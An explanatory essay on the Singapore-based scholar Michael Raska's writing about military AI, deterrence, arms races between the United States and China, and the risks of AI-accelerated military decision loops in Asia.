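# Michael Raska on military AI, strategic stability and arms races in Asia

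## Who is Michael Raska, and what would it mean for AI to destabilise deterrence in Asia?

Michael Raska is a scholar of military innovation who has long worked at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank in Singapore. He studies how armed forces adopt new technology, mostly in East Asia, and since about 2019 much of his writing has been about artificial intelligence.

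Several disputes in the region Raska writes about could end in war, the most dangerous over Taiwan and the Korean peninsula. Most strategists believe that deterrence has helped to keep the peace there. AI would destabilise deterrence if it gave any of the governments involved a new reason to attack early in a crisis or to build up arms in peacetime. Raska has written about topics close to this question for years without making it his main subject.

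### Career and roles

Raska took his doctorate at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. He had also spent time in two countries he later wrote about. In South Korea, he held an air power fellowship in 2003 and worked as an analyst at the Samsung Economic Research Institute in 2005–06. In Israel, he was a fellow at the Hebrew University in 2004. His first book, *Military Innovation in Small States* (Routledge), is about how countries without a great power's resources change their armed forces.

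In 2011 Raska published an article on five waves of thinking about the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), a fundamental change in warfare caused by a combination of new technology, doctrine and organisation. By 2020 he had added a sixth, which he calls the AI wave. He used the phrase in the title of *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (Routledge, 2023), a volume of country studies he edited with Richard Bitzinger, a frequent co-author.

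According to his RSIS staff profile, *Dr Michael Raska*, Raska has done research and teaching for Singapore's Ministry of Defence, its Defence Science and Technology Agency and every branch of the Singapore Armed Forces. Few academics get that close to how militaries buy and absorb technology. He has also therefore worked for one of the governments whose choices he assesses, which is relevant to his writing about Singapore.

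In 2024 he joined the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international body the Dutch government launched in 2023 to work on norms for military AI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, made him a non-resident senior research fellow in 2025 and also lists him as a GC REAIM expert. When he joined HCSS, he said he aimed at "advancing research on defence and military innovation in East Asia" and connecting the findings to Europe's security. His April 2025 policy note for the commission is about the "AI-driven OODA loop", his term for a cycle of military decisions that machines run faster than people can follow.

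His current post is uncertain. In January 2026 RSIS still listed him as Assistant Professor in its Military Transformations Programme, which the school set up in 2003 to study disruptive technologies. By July the staff list on the programme's page, RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme*, had four names and did not include his, though the page still listed his publications. The page also gave a visiting fellow's dates for May and June 2026, so someone had been updating the staff list. He has probably left the programme, though the omission does not prove it.

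In October, Raska (2026) published *Caught Between*, his takeaways from a web talk by the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich in Switzerland. This does not mean he works there, since scholars from anywhere can write for the center's *CSS Blog*, which carries expert analyses and research summaries.

### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing would-be attackers that it would fail or do them more harm than good. It can work against one kind of act and fail against another. In *Harnessing Innovation*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, Morgan credits Washington with deterring outright war with China. Meanwhile, Chinese harassment of smaller militaries, from Taiwan to the Philippines, has grown more frequent and intense despite deeper alliances and rising defence budgets. Unlike the harassment, which is easy to observe, the success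 of deterrence can only be inferred, because Beijing may never have meant to start a war.

Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build arms in peacetime (arms-race stability).

In a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, Chinese ships might begin to close off the island's ports. Many of the American aircraft in the western Pacific sit at a few large bases within range of Chinese missiles, such as Kadena on Okinawa. A Chinese first strike would keep many of those aircraft from taking off, while an American first strike could hit ships in harbour and coastal radars before China had used them. Because both commands know this, each may be afraid to wait, and that fear is enough to start a war neither government wants. Thomas Schelling, the economist who worked out this logic during the Cold War, called it the reciprocal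 fear of surprise attack.

A little arithmetic shows where AI could come in. Let P be the value a government puts on a peaceful end to the crisis, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which its rival does. P is better than F, and F is better than S. If the government thinks its rival will attack with probability p, then waiting is worth pS + (1 − p)P, and striking first looks better once

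p > (P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 0, striking first −60 and being struck first −100. The government then strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If a new targeting system makes striking first more effective and raises its value to −40, the threshold drops to 40%. The rival now has more to lose by waiting, so its threshold falls too. Forces that can survive an attack and hit back, such as submarines at sea, raise the threshold because they make striking first less attractive.

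AI can act on either side of that inequality. Software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images makes a first strike more effective, but it can also lower p by showing a nervous government that the other side's launchers are still in their garages. The effect on crisis stability depends on the technology, on what each side can do with the information, and on what each believes the other can do.

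Korea is an example of the pressure to build up arms. North Korea built a force of ballistic missiles, and in the early 2010s South Korea announced Kill Chain, a plan to find and destroy the launchers before they fire. North Korea has since put more effort into solid-fuel missiles, which need less preparation before launch and so leave South Korea less time to find and strike them. This pattern, in which each state's new capability prompts a response from its rival, is called action-reaction. A peacetime build-up can also worsen a later crisis, because a plan to hit launchers before they fire gives their owner a reason to fire early.

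Either kind of stability can weaken without the other, though. Two rivals competing to put more missiles on submarines would be in an arms race, but each might feel safer about waiting in a crisis. A country could also buy a system that makes a first strike tempting even if no rival provoked the purchase.

Writers on military AI often conflate the risk of an arms race with the risk of instability in a crisis. In a single passage, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that faster information processing pushes adversaries to develop similar capabilities so as not to fall behind, and that shorter decision times leave less room for human judgement in a crisis. Both warnings may be right, but testing the first requires a record of who bought what, when and why, while testing the second requires evidence of how commanders behave under pressure.

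### Telling an arms race from modernisation

In an arms race, each side acquires weapons largely because of what the other acquires. Ordinary modernisation is not an arms race, because armed forces also buy weapons to replace worn-out equipment, adopt new technology, and prepare for more than one possible enemy. Two neighbours can both spend heavily for years without reacting to each other.

The distinction is hard to draw for North Korea's solid-fuel missiles. They look like a response to Kill Chain, but North Korea might have chosen solid fuel even if South Korea had never announced anything, because it is better for most military purposes. The United States moved its land-based missiles to solid fuel in the 1960s for reasons unrelated to South Korea.

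Similar purchases made at about the same time are weak evidence that two countries are responding to each other, because countries that draw on the same civilian technology will tend to buy similar things at similar times anyway. A purchase that makes sense only against a particular system of the rival's, such as software to fool the image recognition in its drones, is better evidence. The other side's response when one side slows down is better still. The purchases were probably linked if the other side slows too, and probably not if it carries on as before. Official statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a military service that wants money has good reason to cite the enemy, whether or not the enemy is why it wants the equipment.

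AI makes the problem worse because analysts cannot count software the way they count missile silos from orbit, and much of the relevant software originates in civilian companies. Procurement records are one source of evidence. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points to a February 2026 report that examined thousands of requests for proposal from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, all published openly in 2023 and 2024.

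Such requests show what a military wants in far more detail than speeches do. They cannot prove on their own that there is an arms race, because they leave out secret programmes, cover only one side, and span two years, a short time to observe one country responding to another. An analyst would have to compare them with American purchases over a longer period and look for links between the two.

Technological competition is an even looser idea. A workshop report from RSIS (2026) describes intensifying technological competition between the United States and China, and traces China's AI effort from early defence-oriented research to a state-supported strategy that aims for global leadership by 2030. A government with that ambition would fund AI regardless of what weapons its rival was buying. Some of the money will reach the armed forces, since China is also drawing its civilian and military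 work closer together. Whether this amounts to an arms race depends on how much of the military spending on AI is a response to American forces.

### What military AI covers

"Killer robots" are a small part of the subject of AI and war, though much public argument concerns them. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies and looks beyond the usual debates about autonomous weapons and targeting. Four uses of AI matter most for stability, and following a single ship through them shows how they differ.

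Sensing comes first. A satellite or drone takes an image, and software picks out a shape and labels it a destroyer. Data analysis then combines that sighting with radio intercepts, port records and last week's positions to estimate where the ship is heading. Decision support uses the estimate to give a commander, for example, a ranked list of threats or a set of possible responses. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks a target without another human decision.

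AI decision support is already used in wartime. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Such a system can affect a crisis even if a human gives every order to fire, because it shapes what that person believes is happening. The Global Challenges Foundation regards the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk, and that concern also applies even if no machine launches a weapon.

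Armed forces also use AI for routine work. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project at the University of Pennsylvania, lists easier workflow and administration alongside better surveillance and faster responses to threats. A program that schedules aircraft maintenance counts as military AI and may make an air force more effective, but it is unlikely to frighten anyone into a first strike. A count of "military AI projects" that includes such programs is therefore a poor measure of stability.

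The uses also depend on one another. The *Regional Security Outlook 2026*, from the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), makes this point about "intelligentized warfare", the Chinese concept of coordinated operations that rely on networked information and data fusion. Such networks are meant to make an armed force faster and better coordinated, but they also deepen its reliance on an unbroken flow of data. CSCAP sees the same dependence in the American and Japanese forces. Interference with that flow can spread uncertainty through the whole system. In the Taiwan example, a commander who expects to lose the network early in a war has another reason not to wait.

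### A student of adoption

Raska usually asks how armed forces turn new devices into new ways of fighting, and why so many fail. In *Caught Between*, he argues that drones, AI and autonomous systems can change within months, while doctrine, procurement and force structures take years. In the RSIS commentary *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), Raska considers what Singapore could learn from Ukraine's drone units and argues that innovation spreads through networks of practitioners who adapt as they go, rather than through orders from above. Ruzic (2026) also focuses on institutions, arguing in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that America's gap in military AI is institutional, not technological. Black holds that organisation, culture and doctrine will shape how far AI disrupts the balance of power.

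Raska treats stability mostly as a consequence of military innovation. Of the titles that RSIS lists under his name, well over a dozen contain "innovation" and none contains "arms race" or "strategic stability", although Manoj Harjani, who coordinates the Military Transformations Programme, used "regional strategic stability" in the title of a 2024 paper. Titles are a crude measure, and Raska has written about deterring North Korea and about deterrence in Singapore's defence planning. Still, the pattern fits RSIS's description of the programme's research, which first examines what gives one military an advantage over another and then "the implications of this for regional strategic stability".

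Starting from adoption is useful because a weapon that an army has bought but cannot use changes little on the battlefield. Someone who knows how slowly armies learn is less likely to mistake a demonstration for a capability. But stability also depends on what rivals believe. A government may rush to match a Chinese or American system that never performs as advertised, or strike early because it fears that system. Studying how well the system's owner has learned to use it would not, by itself, reveal that danger.

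## Does Raska think the United States and China are in an AI arms race?

Raska believes that the United States and China are competing hard over military AI, and that their rivalry is speeding the technology's spread. In his most direct writings on the subject, he does not say whether this rivalry is an arms race. He also doubts that AI will transform warfare as quickly as its promoters expect. He sets out both views most fully in a 2022 chapter published by the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute.

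### What sets the AI wave apart

In *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, Raska gives three reasons for treating AI as a new wave of the revolution in military affairs. The first is rivalry between the United States, China and, to a lesser degree, Russia. The second is that commercial firms now develop much of the AI and armed forces then adapt it, a process known as "spin-on", whereas large defence contractors once drove most military innovation. The third is that the human role in combat is changing as algorithms begin to shape commanders' decisions and some weapons select their own targets.

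Of the three "drivers" Raska names, only the rivalry points towards an arms race. Cheap commercial AI would attract the American and Chinese armed forces even if they had no quarrel, and Raska notes that it also attracts smaller countries such as Singapore and Israel. The changing human role looks more like a result of adopting AI than a cause of it. Raska does not estimate how much of the build-up each driver accounts for, so his account is compatible with either an arms race or two countries modernising side by side while watching each other closely.

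### Cancelling the American advantage

Raska asks whether Chinese or Russian advances in AI can leave American advances "nullified – or at least weakened". He argues that this matters more than whether a new technology will fundamentally change war, which writers on revolutions in military affairs debated for forty years. He raises the question now because, for the first time in decades, the United States faces a rival of similar strength that can carry out its own AI-driven revolution.

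This matters even if AI does not revolutionise war. If American software could find Chinese warships in satellite images within minutes, China could build software that finds American ships just as fast, or cover its own ships with patterns that make the American software misidentify them. Either response would remove the American advantage without changing war much. The second is an example of adversarial machine learning, which means feeding a system false data so that it produces the wrong result. Raska suggests that its effect on international security might be even more disruptive than that of AI itself.

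Raska also argues that as technological leads narrow, new technology becomes more of a strategic necessity. He does not explain why, but both sides have a clear reason to spend more as the gap shrinks. The leading country may lose its lead if it skips a generation of equipment, which it could safely do when it was far ahead, and the country behind might catch up with one more round of investment.

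Whether the spending ever stops depends on what each side would accept. Suppose the American lead in some capability is measured on an invented scale. If Washington feels safe only with a lead of at least 20, and Beijing only when that lead is 0 or less, no lead satisfies both, and at 10 both want to build more. If Washington would accept a lead of 0, the build-up could end there.

In an earlier article, *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*, Raska (2020) described the United States as trying to sustain its military superiority and China as trying to catch up while seeking an edge in a few areas, such as missiles that can hit aircraft carriers. If he was right, there is no obvious point at which both governments would be content. That is an inference from his description, and either government might stop anyway because it ran out of money or had more urgent things to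 buy.

Raska and Bitzinger went further in RSIS's *The Contours of Emerging Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022). They forecast that China's economy would probably overtake America's during the 2030s, after adjusting for inflation, and that its armed forces would roughly match America's by the 2040s. They thought Washington probably could not prevent China from becoming a superpower. The date for military parity is hard to reconcile with Raska's other work. He has spent much of his career explaining why so many armies are bad at absorbing new software, and the size of a country's economy is a poor guide to how well its army can do this.

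### Forty years of promises

Much of his caution comes from the history of the idea. In the NIDS chapter, Raska divides the earlier debate into five stages. In the early 1980s, Soviet strategists theorised that information technology was producing a "military-technical revolution". American strategists adapted the theory in the early 1990s, and by the second half of the decade the debate had become, in Raska's word, "technophilic". Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls that strategists of that time were "buzzing" about the revolution. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon tried to put parts of it into practice under the name "defence transformation". From about 2005, as American troops struggled in Iraq and Afghanistan, the critics gained ground.

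Critics mainly complained that the Pentagon was using "transformation" to justify almost any programme it wanted to fund, and that planners were trying to solve strategic problems with technology while forgetting that enemies adapt. Raska largely agrees. He writes that the promises nearly always went beyond the technology, organisation and budgets available. Armed forces did change, but mostly by adding digital systems to the aircraft, ships and vehicles they already had. He calls the path they followed "distinctly less than revolutionary".

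In *The Sixth RMA Wave: Disruption in Military Affairs?*, a 2020 article listed by RSIS, Raska argued that none of the five earlier waves had fully achieved what its supporters intended. He still expected AI and great-power competition together to bring significant military change. This prediction is hard to disprove because it falls somewhere between a revolution and business as usual.

Raska sees the obstacles to military AI mostly as problems of connecting systems. An air force may have good software for spotting targets, but to use it in real time it must link it to the army's radars, the navy's missiles and everyone's communications, which the services bought separately over decades. Commanders also have to trust the result. He expects success to depend more on steady funding, expertise and institutions that can change how they work than on inventions.

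China has the same problem. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) highlight integration as the key to the PLA's goal of "intelligentization", or building AI into the way it fights. Outside analysts also don't know how much AI will help. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, also for RAND, Burdette considers how AI might shift the balance in contests such as hiding against finding, or quantity against quality, and describes research on how AI will change warfighting as still in its early stages.

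The competition can be real even if people exaggerate its results, and exaggerated promises can make it worse. Governments decide what to buy years before they know how well it will work, and they know even less about how well a rival's purchases will work. A defence planner in Beijing who sees an American demonstration of AI targeting cannot tell whether the system will fail in the field. China could lose a war if the planner wrongly assumes it will fail, but would only waste some money preparing for a system that doesn't work.

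In the 2020 article, Raska describes "cost-imposing" strategies, which some governments use to try to draw a rival into spending on things that matter little. He also recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The plan deepened arguments among Soviet leaders over whether to compete with the United States in space, although the shield was never built.

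### The words Raska uses

Raska comes closest to the phrase "arms race" in two articles. In *Strategic Competition and Future Conflicts in the Indo-Pacific Region*, Raska (2019) writes of a regional "arms competition" (the quotation marks are his). He is describing Southeast Asian countries' responses to China, and says this competition consists of incremental improvements under a mixture of cooperative and competitive pressures. He cites an article by Bitzinger whose title includes the question "A New Arms Race?" about the region, but uses the milder term himself.

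In 2020 he used similar words about the great powers, referring to an "intensifying arms competition for advanced military technologies". He also expected patterns of "challenge, strategic response, and adaptation" to continue shaping long-term rivalries. This is close in meaning to action-reaction, though he does not use that term in either article, in the NIDS chapter or in the 2022 paper with Bitzinger. A response in his sense could be a new doctrine or a way of avoiding the rival's strengths, as well as a purchase of the same kind.

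His best example is Russia. When the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy in 2014, a plan to keep its military lead through technologies such as autonomous systems, Russia responded partly by prioritising nuclear weapons. Raska explains that Moscow saw them as the cheapest way to cancel an American advantage in conventional forces. The service that runs Russia's land-based nuclear missiles took only about 5% of defence spending. Russia also started smaller programmes in AI and other new technologies. Counting only AI projects would miss the larger part of the Russian response.

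The 2019 article describes one half of an action-reaction pattern, in which China responds to the United States. Raska writes that Chinese leaders arguably believed a new revolution in military affairs, led by the United States, was gathering pace and that they had to speed up as a result. But he also lists many other tasks for which the PLA was preparing, including deterring Taiwan from moving towards independence, guarding the borders with India and Russia, fighting piracy and evacuating Chinese citizens from foreign crises. China would have reason to buy some of the equipment for those tasks whatever the Pentagon bought.

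*The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, which Raska edited with Bitzinger (2023), has a similar emphasis. It has chapters on the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Australia, Japan and South Korea. In the introduction, Raska and Bitzinger ask how armies are integrating AI, what strategic impact it has, and which factors affect its adoption. Studies of single countries suit the first and third questions well, but they are less useful for finding an arms race, which requires following two countries' decisions together. The only chapter whose title compares two countries is about Japan and South Korea. The publisher's description does include "technology races" among the issues AI raises, but that is a looser idea than an arms race.

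Raska was among those quoted in *The Next Arms Race*, an April 2023 article in The Japan Times about China's military use of AI, but the headline isn't evidence of what he believes. The title of his 2024 article in the *Georgetown Journal of Asian Affairs*, *Emerging Technologies, Defence Innovation & Military Change*, still frames the subject as military change and continues with a question about how the AI wave will change warfare in East Asia.

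### A test from the summer of 2025

Events in August and September 2025 allow a rough check on both halves of his argument. In 2023, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and vessels by August 2025, at a planned cost of about $1 billion. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, presented it as a way to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. By the deadline, the Pentagon had only hundreds. Press reports blamed unreliable drones, high prices, slow production and trouble finding software that could control many drones from different makers.

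On 3 September 2025, days after the deadline, China held a military parade in Beijing that included several new types of uncrewed combat aircraft. Some appeared to be "wingmen", drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter. The US Air Force had flown the first of its own wingmen, the YFQ-42A, on 27 August.

Replicator fits Raska's caution well, because it promised more than the technology and the organisation could deliver within two years. It is also fair evidence that the United States was reacting to China, because the Pentagon designed the programme around China's advantage in ships and missiles. Hicks had an interest in citing the Chinese threat, but large numbers of cheap drones are a sensible answer to that advantage.

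There is less evidence that China is reacting to the United States. China could not have developed its parade drones in response to a flight one week earlier, and a programme launched in 2023 is unlikely to explain all of them either. In 2021, a Chinese state-owned company exhibited a wingman, the FH-97, that looked very much like the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, which had first flown in 2019. This fits Raska's description of China in 2020 as more of a "fast follower" than an inventor. But copying a rival's design does not prove that a country wanted the aircraft because its rival bought one.

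China's wider buying is also hard to interpret. CSET drew on 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese defence contracts from January 2023 to December 2024, or about 120 a month. The high total shows that AI is a priority for the PLA, but not how many of the contracts were responses to American purchases. The 2025 sequence therefore supports the claim that the United States turned to drones in response to Chinese numbers, but it does not prove that China is reacting to the United States in turn.

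### Mutual anxiety or restored balance?

Jinghan Zeng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong, tried to supply that return link at an RSIS workshop in February 2026, which Seow (2026) summarises in *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security*. Raska is not listed as a participant, so the summary is not evidence of his views.

Zeng described a security dilemma, in which steps that make one country feel safer make its rival feel less safe. American breakthroughs alarm China, which responds with faster innovation at home and tighter regulation. China's growing capability then alarms the United States, which responds with measures such as limits on advanced chip exports. Zeng traced Chinese worries about military AI to the Third Offset Strategy in 2014 and to the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol. An essay from the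 Hoover Institution, an American think tank, supports part of this account, describing perceptions of each other's advances as a key influence on both countries' AI policies.

This is closer to an arms race than anything in Raska's writing, and an article on the website China-US Focus even describes a "spiral of competition" in AI-enabled weapons. Yet much of Zeng's evidence, including AlphaGo, is about civilian technology. China's reaction to ChatGPT included a fear that foreign chatbots would weaken the Communist Party's ideological control, which a government can respond to with censorship rather than weapons. Zeng shows convincingly that each country's progress worries the other, but he offers less evidence that this worry determines which weapons they buy.

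Other speakers at the workshop described forces that his cycle leaves out. Yang Zi of RSIS argued that the PLA was learning from the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones had destroyed much more expensive equipment. China would have reason to copy that success whatever the United States did. Qiaochu Zhang of the European University Institute said that China does not act as a single player on AI, because its defence, technology and foreign ministries want different things. But she also found that fear of the United States makes the defence ministry reluctant to accept limits on military AI, which weakens this objection to Zeng's argument.

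Daniel Balazs, an RSIS research fellow, suggested that two other speakers, Mae Chow and Miguel Alberto Gomez, study the Chinese argument that China's military AI could make the region more stable by preventing an imbalance and limiting the ability of the United States to dominate. Most analysts assume that it makes the region less stable, and Balazs did not claim that the Chinese argument was correct. Chow and Gomez had found that China's advances were raising confidence in Chinese policy circles while making the United States and its allies feel more threatened, so a balance that reassured only China would be unlikely to end a build-up.

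Equality also would not always make a crisis safer. If it came from software that helped China destroy American aircraft on the ground, it would make a Chinese first strike more attractive.

Balazs and Raska are both asking about the moment when Chinese AI cancels an American advantage. Raska does not say whether Asia would be safer afterwards. In the NIDS chapter, he lists strategic stability among the questions AI raises, then moves on to air power. In the 2022 paper, he and Bitzinger expect countries' differing ability to exploit new technology to have a significant impact on "regional security and stability", but they do not say whether the impact would be good or bad.

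## Do faster machine decisions make escalation more likely?

Raska thinks faster machine decisions can make escalation more likely. When machines handle most of a military decision, he argues, the people in charge have less time to think and are less likely to notice the machine's mistakes, so an error could grow into a wider conflict. The argument is plausible, but he does not test it on a real crisis, and in some situations a faster machine would give leaders more time.

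Raska (2025) makes the case most fully in his April note for GC REAIM, *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. It starts from a theory of air combat that is about fifty years old.

### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea, developed the OODA loop in the 1970s. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a manoeuvre and makes it. The enemy responds and the cycle starts again. A pilot who completes the loop faster leaves the enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed.

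Boyd put more weight on orientation, the step in which a person makes sense of what they have seen, than on speed, although people often remember the loop as advice to be quick. Johnson explains in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that Boyd thought heritage, culture, experience and unfolding events shape a person's orientation, which then shapes what they notice, decide and do. A radar officer who expects a missile test will look for different evidence from one who expects a war, and if the expectation is wrong, working faster only leads the officer to the wrong answer sooner.

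Boyd also wanted to wreck the enemy's orientation. He listed the effects, from uncertainty and doubt to panic and chaos, and Price (2023) notes in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* that each is worse than the one before.

Johnson reports that some critics find the loop too simple, too concerned with speed and of little use for managing situations such as a nuclear stand-off. Its defenders treat it as an analogy rather than a tested theory. If the defenders are right, Raska can use the loop to describe how a decision goes wrong, but not as evidence that fast decisions cause escalation.

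Raska had already described a failure of orientation, though without using Boyd's term, in RSIS's *The Myth of a Technology Shield* (2023), published four days after Hamas attacked Israel. He argues that AI-enabled intelligence does not rule out a deadly surprise and that better technology does not guarantee deterrence. Israel had advanced sensors along the Gaza border, but its leaders assumed that Hamas could not break through, and faster processing would probably not have corrected that assumption.

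### Three stages, phase by phase

Raska divides the loop's history into a human-driven past, a technology-augmented present and an AI-driven future. This table condenses his own.

| Phase | Human-driven | Technology-augmented | AI-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Pilots rely on their eyes and basic sensors | Satellites, drones and radar supply live data | AI predicts events from combined physical, space and cyber data |
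| Orient | People interpret events through training and experience | AI merges intelligence and picks out patterns | Learning systems keep revising their model of the situation and the enemy |
| Decide | Commanders use intuition, doctrine and rules of engagement | Software suggests options and handles some urgent cases | Machines decide, with limited human oversight |
| Act | People carry out orders at human speed | Partly automated systems, such as missile defences, respond quickly | Machines pass orders to one another under rules people set beforehand |

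The human-driven loop often worked badly. Raska writes that American pilots over Vietnam had patchy radar coverage, rigid tactics and the AIM-7 Sparrow missile, which succeeded less than 12% of the time. The US Navy responded in 1969 with Top Gun, a school for realistic air combat training, and pilots' performance improved greatly. The Air Force followed in 1975 with its Red Flag exercises. Both programmes aimed to improve the pilot's orientation more than the aircraft.

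Raska's examples of the present stage include Ukrainian drones that locate enemy positions without GPS and Singapore's trials of command software that matches weapons to targets. People can still disagree with the software's suggestions. In the AI-driven stage, which he also calls the "Super-OODA loop", Raska expects orientation to become "computational" and deciding and acting to become hard to tell apart, leaving people to set a mission's limits or supervise from a distance.

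Raska also writes that great-power rivalry, one source of the pressure for speed, "triggered a race for military-technological superiority", which is firmer language than he used in his 2022 chapter.

### How a fast loop could lead to a wider war

Raska describes a chain of events that begins when AI takes over orientation. He worries that such software will be brittle, performing well in controlled conditions but failing when an enemy does something unexpected. One reason, according to Johnson, whose work Raska draws on, is that machine predictions get worse where data are scarce, and data on nuclear war are very scarce.

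When machines interpret events and act on them within milliseconds, officers lose the time they used to have to ask whether a response was proportionate or would provoke something worse. They may also be unable to check where an output came from or why the system produced it. An adversary can then feed the system false data, such as radio signals that make fishing boats look like warships. The system picks the wrong target or sets off an escalation that neither government intended.

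Raska calls the uncertainty in the middle of this chain the "digital fog of war". Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, attributed the fog of war to the confusion of the battlefield, while Raska attributes the digital kind to the volume of data, the speed of processing and the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its answer. If three programs warn of a missile launch but two of them use the same satellite feed, an officer in a hurry may count three confirmations when there are only two sources. Raska had used the phrase earlier in the title of a newspaper commentary, *Israel-Hamas Conflict Risks Getting Lost in the Digital Fog of War* (2023). In the 2025 note he adds that the result could be Boyd's spiral of confusion "in reverse", apparently meaning that an army could confuse itself in the way Boyd wanted to confuse the enemy.

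An ordinary software error could have the same effect as false data, so the chain does not require an adversary. Its last step is the weakest, because a mistaken attack leads to a wider war only if the other side hits back and the exchange continues. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate. Raska's argument is therefore strongest where both sides have automated their responses, since nobody could choose to let an incident pass.

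Three months before the GC REAIM note, Raska was more enthusiastic. *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (Raska, 2025) mostly describes the military advantage of AI. He writes that AI can sort drone footage in seconds where people might take hours, and expects that within two decades machines will intercept hypersonic missiles under preset rules, without the usual human oversight. He mentions hacking, decoys and false data, but discusses escalation only near the end, as a risk that could rise if countries do not agree on ethical limits.

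In the April note, Raska attributes the danger to the design of the decision system, so agreement on ethics would not remove it. He also explains that "super" is not meant as praise. The change in emphasis may be partly due to the audience, since GC REAIM exists to deal with the risks of military AI. In the later text, he still promises "profound strategic and operational advantages".

Raska also presents both sides of the argument in his 2024 RSIS commentary, *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword*. He credits AI-assisted air defences with much of the success against more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles on 13 April 2024. He then discusses Lavender, a database that Israeli journalists said the army was using to choose bombing targets in Gaza with little human oversight. The army rejected that account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*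 concludes that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

Raska warns in the same commentary that advanced military AI could start a race for autonomous weapons and make escalation more likely "by favouring machine-driven decisions over human judgment". He also warns of "the risk of an escalating arms race" in East Asia. This is blunter than the "arms competition" of his 2019 and 2020 articles, but it is still a warning about the future.

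His own example of the air defences complicates the warning, because machine-speed decisions may have helped to contain the crisis between Israel and Iran. Israel answered the Iranian attack with a small strike near Isfahan, and restraint would have been much harder if the missiles had killed hundreds of people. The risk of escalation also depends heavily on what the machine is deciding. Attacking a launcher by mistake could start a war, while shooting down an incoming missile by mistake usually just wastes an interceptor.

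Raska says that the AI-driven loop "remains largely academic and theoretical". Neither of his 2025 texts applies the argument to Taiwan, Korea or any other named Asian crisis, or to the command of nuclear weapons. He has therefore not shown that the Chinese or American armed forces would let software interpret events in the Taiwan Strait, or that a mistake there would reach someone able to start a war before anyone caught it. He also has not shown that confusion in a conventional battle would bring either government closer to using nuclear weapons.

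### When speed buys time

A hypothetical example, not Raska's, shows how speed could work either way. A missile will arrive in 10 minutes. If analysts need 6 minutes to work out what it is and where it is going, leaders have 4 minutes to deliberate. If AI cuts the analysis to 1 minute, leaders have 9.

The gain disappears if leaders fear that the missile is the start of a first strike against their own launchers. They may then decide that they must fire back within 5 minutes of detection, which leaves 4 minutes to deliberate, the same as before. If they set the deadline at 3 minutes, they have only 2. Deliberation time is the deadline minus the analysis time, so leaders have less of it if fear leads them to shorten the deadline by more than AI shortens the analysis.

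Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, thinks the speed of AI could make escalation either more or less likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that faster detection of a launch could "buy back time" for leaders. But he thinks AI could also speed up conventional war so much that governments fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. He sees no evidence yet that settles the question.

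Horowitz thinks the most important factor is how confident a government is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Leaders who trust that their submarines will survive do not have to respond before the missile lands, so the deadline in the example does not apply to them. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. If he is right, Raska's chain is a more serious worry on the Korean peninsula than between the United States and China, although neither scholar makes that comparison.

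China might still lose confidence if it believed that American AI could find its mobile missiles. Horowitz doubts that finding them would be enough, because an attacker would also have to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved.

He also questions whether armed forces would hand over the most important judgements to machines, because they test their systems, want to control their weapons, and have leaders who dislike limiting their own options. This is a good reply to fears about nuclear launch, where the standard of trust is very high. It is less reassuring about drones and other conventional weapons, because if an enemy jams the radio link, their owner has a strong reason to let them act alone.

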